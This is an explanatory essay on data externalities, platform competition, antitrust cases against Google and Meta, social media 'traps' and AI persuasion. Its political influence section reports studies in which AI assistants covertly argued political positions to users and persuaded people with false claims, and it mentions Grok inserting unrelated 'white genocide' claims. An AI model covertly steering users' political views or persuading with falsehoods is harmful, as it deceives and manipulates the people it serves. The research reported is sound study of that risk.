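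The externality remains when data is anonymous. When consumers look alike in advance, the company in this model prefers anonymous data, which the producer can use to estimate overall demand. As the number of consumers grows, each person's data affects the average less, so her payment shrinks too. Bergemann and colleagues think this helps explain the "privacy paradox", in which people who claim to value privacy give it up for small rewards.

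### Why competition between platforms need not help

Whether competition reduces the harm depends on which firms are competing. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) studies sellers that use data to set prices. Suppose an insurance policy costs nothing to provide, and some people would pay 3 for it and others only 1. An insurer with no rivals charges 3 if it thinks more than a third of people like Eva would pay that much, and otherwise charges 1.

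If Ana's data raises the insurer's estimate from 30% to 40%, Eva's price rises from 1 to 3, and she pays more or goes without insurance. If the data lowers the estimate from 40% to 30%, Eva gets a discount. With perfect competition among insurers, the price would equal the cost whatever they believed about Eva, and Ana's data would not affect her.

Competition among platforms that collect data is less reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two platforms that bid for users' data and provide a service that improves as more people join. Someone who dislikes what similar users reveal about her can move to the platform with fewer of them. This may raise the price of data, but it also splits up people who would have been better off on one platform. In some cases, society is worse off with two platforms than with a monopoly.

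When people who care about privacy resemble people who don't, a rival platform can also attract some of the less concerned users and pay for their data, so the excessive sharing continues. But if people gain enough from being on the same platform, the threat that they will all leave together can produce the best outcome, and competition can then do better than monopoly.

In the model, a platform learns nothing about people who don't use it, so a person can escape by leaving. Real platforms can sometimes learn about non-users too. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds Meta's victory over privacy claims* describes a lawsuit by Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account and objected that the company had analysed his face in photographs that included him and other non-users. Meta won the case, which concerned an Illinois privacy law.

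### What AI could change

The theorem treats the correlation between people as fixed, but AI could help a platform find and use resemblances it had missed. If this raised the usable correlation between Ana and another seller from 0.5 to 0.9, the other seller's record would reveal 0.405 about her instead of 0.125, and the price she would accept would fall from 0.61 to 0.33.

AI could also extract more from each record, with a less predictable effect on the price. Suppose better software cuts the variance of the error in each twin's record from 1 to 0.25. The two records together then reveal 0.854 about each twin instead of 0.627, yet the price of each record falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31, because each twin's record also reveals more about the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the price would rise from 0.61 to 0.91. In both cases the platform learns more and the loss of privacy grows.

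There is good evidence that language models can infer things people did not mean to share. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) cites security research in which models inferred sensitive traits from users' text and images, and evidence that such leaks can build up over repeated conversations. This research concerns what a model can learn about a person from her own messages, so it supports the idea that AI gets more out of each record. It is weaker support for the idea that AI can infer the traits of people who have shared nothing.

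A model might guess from Ana's question about soft cheese that she is pregnant, but only because it learned from other people's writing who tends to ask such questions. If she opts out of training, the developer can't train on her question, but a model trained on other people's conversations can still make the guess.

AI is more likely to increase the harm than to lower the price of data. Most users were already getting no money for theirs before language models arrived, so the price can hardly fall. But a platform can use a better model to infer more from records it has held for years, which people agreed to share when such inferences were much harder to make.

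### When sharing is a good thing

Many uses of data benefit other people. Traffic forecasts and spam filters, for example, learn from everyone who uses them. Bergemann and colleagues describe patients who have different needs for a treatment but all misjudge their need in the same way. By comparing many patients' opinions, each can correct for the shared mistake and judge her own need better.

When one person's data helps others, people may share too little. Ana has little reason to contribute her location, because she gets the traffic forecast either way. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the company's profit equals the total gain to society minus the data externalities. A harmful externality therefore makes the trade more profitable, because people accept less for their data, while a helpful one can make a worthwhile trade unprofitable. The same record can both help and harm, as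 Ana's location helps other drivers but also reveals where she sleeps.

The harm in the twins' example also depends on how much they value privacy. If each valued it at 0.5 per unit instead of 1.5, the sale would cause them a combined loss of 0.627 and bring the platform 1.254, so society would gain. Each twin would still be worse off, because the platform would pay only 0.111 for a loss of 0.313. The problem would then be how the gains are divided, not too much sharing. Ana may also want the platform to know her better when it uses what it learns to recommend a film she enjoys, which the model of Acemoglu and colleagues does not allow for.

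Low prices alone don't show how much people value privacy. Someone who accepts 0.333 for her record might value privacy at 1.5 per unit but have a twin who has already sold, or she might value it at 0.67 and resemble nobody. An experiment could help separate these explanations by truthfully telling some participants that the buyer already holds data from many people like them. If they accepted much less than the others, the externality would explain part of the low price.

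### Suing for the missing payment

Some users blame Meta's market power instead. In 2020 Maximilian Klein and Sarah Grabert sued the company in a US federal court, claiming that it had gained a monopoly partly by deceiving people about privacy. Their economist, Nicholas Economides, argued that with proper competition Meta would have had to pay each user $5 a month for their data. Judge James Donato excluded his testimony. Courthouse News reported that the judge found no reliable economic literature to show that Facebook would have competed by paying users rather than by improving its service. With the testimony excluded, he dismissed the case.

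The users have appealed, arguing that a jury should have judged the economist's opinion. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* reports Meta's reply that it has always responded to rivals with better products, such as Stories after Snapchat's success and Reels after TikTok's. Meta also objected that Economides assigned the same $5 to people who hardly use Facebook and never click on ads.

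Meta's examples are a fair reason to doubt the $5 figure. The data externality is another, but it also complicates the users' case because it can keep the price of data low even without a monopoly. Competition could also have given users fewer advertisements or less tracking instead of payments.

In Britain, the competition lawyer Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is suing Meta on behalf of Facebook users for about £3 billion. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026), she alleges that Meta abused a dominant position by making people give up data about their activities outside Facebook in order to use Facebook, and that it would otherwise have paid for permission. Meta argues that it would never have paid.

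In July 2026 the Court of Appeal refused to rule out "user damages" in competition cases. User damages are a reasonable fee for using something without the right to do so, even if the owner lost no money. For example, if someone parks on Ana's empty land without asking, she may be able to claim a parking fee even though she had no other use for the land. The trial is due to begin in October 2028, according to One Essex Court's *Meta's user damages appeal dismissed by the Court of Appeal* (2026).

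A court that awarded such a fee would have to decide what data is worth, and the twins' example gives three possible values. Ana would accept 0.333 if Eva had already sold and 0.75 if Eva had not, while her total loss of privacy when both sell is 0.94. The lowest figure is closest to a market price, but it is low only because the platform already has Eva's data.

### Treating data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that companies wrongly treat data as a by-product that is free to collect. They say people who produce data do useful work and should be paid for it. A few large buyers dominate the market, so they suggest that competition, regulation and a movement of data workers could give users more bargaining power.

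The average payment for a person's data might be small. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) reports that Reddit made separate $60 million deals with Google and OpenAI for access to posts by its 50 million users. If Reddit had passed on all the money, each user would have received an average of $2.40. These deals cover only posts, and Meta or Google may earn much more from tracking people.

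Paying individuals more does not necessarily reduce the harm to others. If a law set a minimum price of 0.5 per record, the platform would still buy from both twins, and each would still be 0.44 worse off than if neither had sold. A much higher minimum would prevent the sale, but also prevent sales that benefit everyone.

The twins in the example would do better by bargaining together. If they could agree to sell together or not at all, they would want at least 1.881, and the platform would not buy because the data is worth only 1.254 to it. If each valued privacy at 0.5, they would sell, but could demand more than the 0.222 they would get in total by selling separately. A real union would have to include most of the people who resemble its members, because otherwise the platform could learn about the members from people who had not joined.

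Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator that would receive everyone's data and remove whatever reveals something about people who don't want to share. If Eva refused, the platform would get a version of Ana's record that was useless for guessing Eva's risk. The twins would then have no reason to sell cheaply, and at a value of 1.5 per unit neither would sell. But the mediator needs Eva's data to know what to remove, so she would have to trust it with the record she wants to keep private.

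## Market failure or harm to society

In the twins' example, people can still sell their data too cheaply when platforms compete for it. More competition might therefore not reduce some of the harms that critics blame on monopoly.

To sort these harms by cause, suppose a court splits a dominant platform into five equal firms, which start with the old firm's practices but can change them as they compete. Harms that fade over the next few years came from a lack of competition, while those that remain have other causes, so breaking up companies won't fix them.

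### Four views of the harm

Some economists and lawyers doubt that large platforms do any special harm, because people pay nothing for search or social media and can leave when something better comes along. Varian (2020), who was Google's chief economist at the time, examined common accusations against Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft in *Seven deadly sins of tech?*, including weak competition and high switching costs. He argued that these companies compete hard with one another.

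Varian complained in *Use and Abuse of Network Effects* (2017) that non-economists often confuse network effects with learning by doing. On this view, a search engine that improves as its engineers study clicks is like an aircraft maker whose costs fall with each plane it builds. *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots?* also questions whether improvement from data is a network effect, and warns against assuming that network effects are a market failure. The name matters less than the result, though, since learning from users tips the market in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model.

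The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to ACCC's Digital Platform Services Inquiry*, sent to Australia's competition regulator, makes a fuller case. It lists leaders that lost their position, including AOL in messaging, BlackBerry in smartphones and Yahoo in online media, and points out that ChatGPT beat the assistants of companies with far more data. It also warns that intervention has drawbacks, citing an early estimate that clicks from Google ads to hotel websites fell by 17.6% after Google changed its pages to comply with the Digital Markets Act.

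The main weakness of this case is that Google has led web search for more than twenty years, even as smartphones and then chatbots arrived. AOL's fall shows that leaders can lose, but not that today's leaders soon will. ChatGPT is better evidence, although Gemini has gained a good deal of ground since the centre wrote.

Other economists accept that platforms are useful but think users and advertisers would get a better deal with more competition. The Stigler Center's *Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms Final Report* (2019) is the best-known statement of this view. Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, chaired the committee's subcommittee on market structure. A free service can still give users a bad deal, for example by showing more advertisements than it could under competition. Users may also pay indirectly. If hotels have to spend more on clicks, some of that cost ends up in room prices.

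Scott Morton's subcommittee wanted stronger antitrust enforcement and a new regulator for digital markets, since it doubted that court cases would be enough. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that slow cases are a reason to give competition authorities more staff and faster procedures. It sees the difficulty of winning cases as partly a safeguard, because the same conduct can help or harm consumers depending on the market. The size of the harm is also in doubt, since Allcott and colleagues estimated it for search at only about $6 per user a year, excluding harm to advertisers and innovation.

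The Stigler committee saw harm beyond prices and quality. According to ProMarket, the Stigler Center's own publication, the committee described the platforms' combined economic, media, data and political power as "incredibly dangerous for our democracies".

Tim Wu, the legal scholar who criticised Thompson's theory of aggregators, is most concerned with that danger. His book *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) argues that Congress passed the antitrust laws partly to limit private power, and that American judges later narrowed them to protecting consumers, mostly from high prices. He fears that extreme concentration breeds inequality and resentment, which extremist politicians can exploit. Lina Khan made a related argument in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). Amazon kept its prices low and accepted years of thin profits while it became a service that its own rivals depended on. A regulator who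 looked only at prices would have seen nothing wrong. Khan later applied the lesson to AI as FTC chair, saying "we don't want to repeat the missteps of the past with AI".

*Invigorating Antitrust Without Stifling Economic Progress* (Hovenkamp, 2025) supports stronger enforcement against dominant technology firms but objects to judging a firm by its size instead of its conduct. A company can grow large because people like its products, and a rule against size would punish that too. Some scholars in ProMarket's *Digital Platforms and Concentration* (2018) doubt that antitrust is the right tool against the political power of large corporations. Small firms can have plenty of political influence when they organise. American car dealers, most of them local businesses, have persuaded many states to stop carmakers from selling directly to the public.

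In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies such as Google take records of people's lives as free raw material, use them to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. Because a prediction is worth more if it comes true, the companies also gain by steering people's behaviour. This objection would apply to a firm of any size, and Zuboff warns that breaking up Google or Facebook could produce several smaller firms in the same business.

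Critics of this view can point out that many people would rather see advertisements than pay. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that people with little money have gained most from free services and would lose most if companies switched to subscriptions. It is also unclear how well companies can steer people, since changing what someone wants is much harder than finding likely buyers for advertisers.

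### Prices, quality, privacy and publishers

The most promising reason to break up Google is to lower advertising prices. Judge Mehta found in 2024 that Google had raised the price of its text advertisements without worrying about competitors. If Google were split into five search engines, they might have to worry about one another, but that depends on whether people use more than one. If Ana uses only one, a repair firm that wants to reach her has to advertise there, and that engine can still charge a high price. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The five would compete harder for Ana than for the repair firm, so more of the benefit might go to her, perhaps as fewer advertisements. If she used two engines, the repair firm could advertise on the cheaper one.

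Search quality could rise or fall. Splitting Google's search records evenly would leave each firm with about a fifth of the old Google's data, a loss of 2.3 doublings. By the Bing estimate, this would reduce each firm's clicks on the top result by a little over 1 percentage point, and perhaps by more on rare queries. Each would still have about three times as much data as Bing, and would compete with rivals of its own size. Whether that competition made up for the lost data would depend on users trying more than one engine and noticing which was better.

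A break-up would do much less for privacy, because other people's data would still reveal information about Ana. In the earlier example, the records of 100 people who loosely resembled her revealed 0.485 about her. If a court gave five firms 20 of those records each, every firm could still learn 0.435, only about a tenth less, and five firms would have information about her instead of one. Real platforms have so many users that the reduction would be even smaller.

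Competition could also help if firms tried to win users by promising to collect less data. But advertising gives all five firms a reason to know their users well. Bonatti, who co-wrote *The Economics of Social Data*, finds that platforms use data both to match people with suitable products and to increase advertisers' market power. Ana may see a dishwasher that suits her better and pay more for it. More competition between platforms might not lower that price, though more competition between dishwasher makers would.

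Breaking up Google would help some publishers get paid, but they would still lose visitors to AI answers, because readers satisfied by a summary have less reason to visit the site, whichever firm provides it. If five equal firms with similar AI features replaced Google, the site that estimated it would lose 21% of its Google clicks by leaving would lose only about 4% by leaving one of them. A newspaper with exclusive reporting could then threaten to leave unless the firm paid, though a recipe site still could not, because it is easy to replace.

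### Attention and the social media trap

Economists usually measure the value of a free service by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows how this measure can mislead. Someone whose friends are all on TikTok may demand a lot of money to leave alone, because she would miss their jokes, plans and gossip, and still wish that nobody had ever joined.

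In 2023 the economists surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram. Each student made a series of choices between money and quitting for four weeks, knowing that the researchers might carry out one of the choices. The researchers asked for three amounts:

- what a student would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stayed
- what she would need to be paid to quit if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at her university to quit for money
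- what she would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at her university to quit together, including her

TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to quit alone and $39 to quit when others were being asked to, but they would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. The corresponding figures for Instagram were $47, $37 and $6. People who didn't use the platforms would have paid more, an average of $65 to get others off TikTok and $39 to get them off Instagram.

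The averages fit on one scale if a campus without TikTok counts as zero. If everyone is on TikTok, including Ana, she is at −$24. She wants $55 to leave on her own, so being the only one without it puts her at −$79. The $39 is roughly her gain from using it when few others do, assuming she loses nothing by staying off an app that hardly anyone uses.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
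| Ana uses it, but few others on campus do | +$39 | +$37 |
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including Ana | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except Ana | −$79 | −$53 |

An ordinary estimate puts the benefit at $55, the difference between −$79 and −$24. It counts Ana's relief from missing out as a benefit of TikTok, although TikTok created the problem. The estimate would be right if other people's use of TikTok didn't harm her when she stayed off it, as is the case with most products.

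The table also shows why an agreement to quit might not last. When Ana's friends all moved to a better messaging app, none had a reason to go back. But if they all quit TikTok, each would be better off returning alone, at +$39 instead of $0. A group would need a way to hold its members to the agreement. Some of the economists have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in this finding.

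It is unclear how far the result applies beyond these students. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and people who dislike social media may have been more willing to take part. No campus quit together, because that would have required recruiting two-thirds of its students. In the Instagram survey, participants on average thought there was a 45% chance of that happening. Those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more, which is somewhat reassuring.

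The evidence is also weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 for everyone to quit, but the median Instagram user would have needed to be paid $10 to accept that. By this measure, most Instagram users in the sample were better off with the platform, and the average is negative because the others disliked it so much. But when asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. The share of trapped users evidently depends on the question, but it was at least a third on every measure.

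As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about phone maps. Users still valued the maps when everyone would have to give them up, and only 5% wanted a world without them. The value did fall, perhaps because some people dislike large technology companies or other people's phone habits. This dislike may also explain a little of the result for social media.

The trap does not depend on monopoly. Almost everyone in the study used more than one platform, and a federal court has since found that TikTok and Instagram compete with each other. Both apps still had negative average values. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, says it is not obvious that dividing the market among more platforms would help. If each of five apps had a fifth of the campus, Ana would miss less by avoiding any one of them. But if her friends opened accounts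 on all five, as people tend to do with existing apps, she would have to keep up with five apps.

Companies can also profit by making things worse for people who don't use their platforms. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. The brief suggests that feeds and notifications could favour whatever people would most regret missing. AI could make this easier, since a recommendation system that maximises use might learn to exploit the fear of missing out without anyone planning it. All five firms would have the same incentive.

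Scott Morton is more hopeful. *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, which she also co-wrote, argues that with more choice some firms would compete by offering safer products. That may happen, but so far competition has mostly had the opposite effect. Meta answered TikTok with Reels, which kept people on Instagram for longer. A break-up could worsen the capture of attention more easily than any other harm in the five-firm test.

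### Political influence and persuasive AI

Platforms can have political power by influencing politicians, for example through lobbying or threats to withdraw a service, and by influencing what voters see and believe. A break-up would weaken their power over politicians, since no successor company could threaten to cut off nearly everyone's search engine. The successors might still lobby together against a law that all of them disliked.

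AI assistants could strengthen the second kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. They compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

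| Persuader | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Many of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising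 firm.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy it. They also note that if every campaign used the same few models, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. But cheap and skilful persuasion might help a small charity compete with a rich one.

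When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a policy, which few users of an assistant do on an ordinary day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an assistant's owner tries to persuade users without telling them. They built their own assistant and had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

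For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view. The researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted votes by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation shifted them by 21.

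The 1-point estimate has a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7, so there may be no effect. A finer measure that combined three questions did show a small shift, about a tenth as large as the shift from the open conversation.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But the people who did see the argument changed their minds only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation. The covert mentions were shorter, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

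Timing explains some of the gap between 1 and 21 points. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, when it was strongest. In the covert group, people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey showed an effect about three times the group's average. These people may differ from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect fades, so the gap would probably have narrowed after a few months.

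The studies are reasonably consistent. AI is very good at persuading people who will sit through an argument, but an assistant's owner has few chances to start one without the user noticing. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Real companies have been less subtle. In May 2025, Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people noticed at once.

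Even 1 point could matter if nearly everyone used the same assistant. Suppose 10 million people vote on a proposal, 6 million of them use one assistant, and its owner moves 1% of its users. That is 60,000 votes, enough to decide a close result. If five firms each had 1.2 million of those users, each could move 12,000 votes. If three pushed one way and two the other, the net effect would be 12,000 votes. But competition protects voters only where the owners disagree. If the proposal were a tax on AI companies, all five might push the same way, and the total would be 60,000 again.

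This calculation uses a number that the experiment did not quite measure. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant argued with supporters and opponents alike, while a company with a cause would push everyone in the same direction. The covert effect also seemed larger when the assistant argued for basic income than when it argued against, because arguments in favour were easier to slip into a conversation.

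Neither study compared one dominant assistant with several. People in the covert group could have gone back to ChatGPT when the study ended, so a real company would take their reluctance to continue seriously. With no good alternative, they might have complained and stayed. Participants were paid to use the assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have left.

These experiments provide the least evidence about a dominant assistant's most obvious opportunity for influence, which is answering political questions that users raise themselves. When someone asks which candidate has the better health policy, the assistant's owner could influence her through the facts it includes or omits. Such questions are still uncommon. According to Anthropic's figures, which Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections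 or voting. The researchers also changed only the assistant's instructions, and a company that trained a model to persuade might have more influence.

Covert persuasion has to appear in what the assistant writes, so outsiders can look for it. They could ask an assistant the same questions every week and watch for changes in its answers. That would catch a sudden shift like Grok's but could miss a slant that had been there from the start. With five independent assistants, an auditor could compare their answers to the same question, and a reader who doubted one could ask another.

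## Remedies and what each can fix

Splitting a platform into five firms is only a thought experiment, and American judges have refused to order anything like it. Courts and regulators have chosen milder remedies, most of which address only one step in the argument. Giving Bing more data doesn't help people who never think about switching search engines, and letting people choose the assistant on their phones doesn't help a newspaper that loses readers to AI answers.

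| Remedy | Link it would weaken | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on default deals | 1: a few platforms have most users | A US court banned exclusive deals but still allows payments |
| Break-up | 1, 2 or 5, depending on which business the owner must sell | US courts have refused it in three cases |
| Data sharing | 3: rivals cannot collect the data | A US court and the European Commission require it; Google is appealing against both |
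| Opening devices | 5: platforms extend their position into AI | The Commission requires it on Android from July 2027; Google is appealing |
| Portability | 1 and 5 | EU law gives people a right to move their personal data |
| Privacy law | 3 and 6: people are worse off | The EU's GDPR limits the use of data but has not stopped Meta from training AI on public posts |

### What the court found in United States v. Google

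In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) explains his 2024 ruling against Google and the remedies he chose. For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine on their products. The contracts were exclusive and covered about half of all searches in the United States. Mehta found that they denied rivals the best route to users and the searches those rivals needed to improve. He also found that the contracts discouraged investment in search and let Google raise the price of text advertisements, which helped it pay for the next contracts.

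The ruling supports links 1 and 3, since it found that Google's hold on defaults deprived rivals of data. But Mehta also attributed Google's dominance to its engineers and business decisions, and noted that Microsoft had missed the move to mobile phones. In his view, default bias and network effects are features of the search market, and Google's default contracts ensured that it benefited from them most.

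This affected the remedy because Mehta held that its severity should depend on how strongly the evidence connects the illegal conduct to the monopoly's survival. He thought the evidence justified changing how Google behaves but not breaking it up.

No witness at the original trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta found the market for AI products highly competitive. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7%. The 85% estimate is probably the source of the American Economic Liberties Project's starting figure. Mehta still wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over to AI, so he included AI companies among those that could benefit from the remedies.

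In a second opinion, issued in December 2025, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided which AI products the judgment covers. The government wanted to include anything that uses generative AI, and Google proposed a much narrower list. Mehta chose products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information. The judgment therefore covers the Gemini app, but not AI features in Gmail or Google Photos that do other things. It also doesn't give rival assistants access to the receipt in Ana's inbox, although personal context may be a bigger advantage for Google than its search records.

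### What the judgment requires

| Subject | What Mehta ordered | What he refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default deals | No exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app; Google can't make payment for one app depend on placing another, or on keeping an app for more than a year | A ban on payments |
| Data | Google must give qualified competitors some search index data and some records of users' behaviour | Sharing of advertising data |
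| Search results | Google must sell qualified competitors its results and text advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms | – |
| Ownership | – | A sale of Chrome, and a possible later sale of Android |
| Users | – | Choice screens and a public education campaign |
| Advertisers | Google must disclose important changes to its advertising auctions | More detailed data about individual searches |
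| Publishers | – | More control over how Google uses their content |

To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest in competing with Google. Google persuaded Mehta to make competitors requalify every year. The government called that red tape, but Mehta worried that a company could drop its plans to compete and misuse the data it had received. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

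The judgment lasts six years and was due to take effect 60 days after Mehta entered it, with a technical committee to help enforce it. News reports give little detail on how much of it Google has carried out. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained to the court in October 2026 that the Department of Justice and the states were demanding more than the order required. Almost a year after the judgment, the two sides evidently still disagreed about what it meant.

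Both sides have also appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn the monopoly finding. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The government wants to keep the finding and strengthen the remedies. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked the court to hear oral argument as early as 9 December 2026. As of 5 December, news reports had not given a confirmed date.

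### Limits on default deals

Mehta refused to ban payments for defaults because he thought losing the income would seriously hurt the companies that receive them, and their customers. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to reverse this decision. The states argue that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

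A ban on paying for defaults would help rivals only if the companies that sell them then chose another search engine. Suppose Google pays Apple $20 billion a year. If Apple would keep Google without the payment because its customers prefer it, a ban would leave the default unchanged and save Google $20 billion a year. If Apple would switch to Bing or develop its own search engine, the ban could move a large share of searches away from Google. Google told the court that the government had presented no evidence that any browser developer, phone maker or carrier wanted a different default.

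Huawei's move to Yandex in Turkey is some evidence that companies switch when they are free to, at least where they have a strong alternative. But in the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, making Bing the default everywhere left users much worse off, so the remedy could weaken Google and still hurt the users it was meant to help.

Mehta's milder rules at least let other companies buy a place on the same phone. In his 2025 opinion, he described a deal under which Motorola would install the AI company Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users could not wake it by voice. A ban on exclusivity gives a newcomer a chance to be on the phone but not an equal position there.

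Mehta also found no good evidence that choice screens increase competition among search engines, and most of the European evidence agrees. According to PPC Land, a University of Antwerp analysis found that the Digital Markets Act had moved about six million EU users to Firefox while Google kept about 90% of the search market. People who switch from Chrome to Firefox can still search with Google, so a remedy can increase competition among browsers without increasing it among search engines.

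### Why courts have refused break-ups

American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta thought the government had overreached in seeking the sale of Chrome and Android because Google had not used either to impose its illegal contracts. In the Meta case, the court found no current monopoly, so it did not have to choose a remedy.

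The third case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to manage its space and an ad exchange to auction it, and Google owns a leading product of each kind. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally tied the two together. Google had also set rules that disadvantaged rivals, and had overcharged publishers. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) recounts that the Department of Justice and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both. In September 2026 she refused and instead ordered Google to change its behaviour.

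The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and noted that Google must integrate its products closely with those of its rivals. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the judges in both Google cases found that the company broke the law but let it keep the tools it had used to do so. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

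Vaheesan has a point about incentives. If Google sold its ad exchange, the new owner would have no reason to favour Google's ad server, whereas a rule against favouritism works only if someone notices when Google breaks it. Neither remedy would stop publishers losing readers to AI answers.

The refusals don't show whether a break-up would have worked. Selling Chrome would have taken away one of the places where people come across Gemini, so it might have weakened link 5. The effect on search is harder to predict, because Chrome's new owner would probably have sold the default search position to the highest bidder, which could well have been Google as long as such payments were legal.

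### Why Europe's first data offer failed

The Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with rivals since March 2024. Google's first offer attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample, according to PPC Land. One reason was that Google withheld any query typed by fewer than 30 signed-in users, so rivals got mostly common searches, which they could already handle best.

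On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set new terms:

| | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries a rival receives | Those that 30 signed-in users typed in identical words | Those whose every name, number and word appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users, unless unusually long |
| Distinct queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form | Quarterly totals | A separate record for each search, in daily batches |
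| Age | About 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Behaviour | Clicks | Clicks, viewing time, hovering and scrolling |
| Location | Country | Regions of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Price | Up to €9.9 million for a full quarter | Google's extra costs plus a limited return |
| AI chatbots | Not eligible | Eligible if they search the web |

Suppose Ana types "XK200 dishwasher leaks only when warm". Nobody else has ever typed that exact query, so Google's first offer would have excluded it. Under the new terms, a rival receives it if more than 50 signed-in users have used each of its words, including "XK200", in any search. If she adds her phone number, the rival receives none of the query.

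To qualify, a company must have run a search engine in the EU for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has declared 159.1 million. Licensees can use the data to choose which pages to store, to rank results and to ground an assistant's answers. They can't use it to train general-purpose AI models, to build advertising profiles or to copy Google's results systematically. An independent auditor must check each company before it receives any data, and regularly afterwards.

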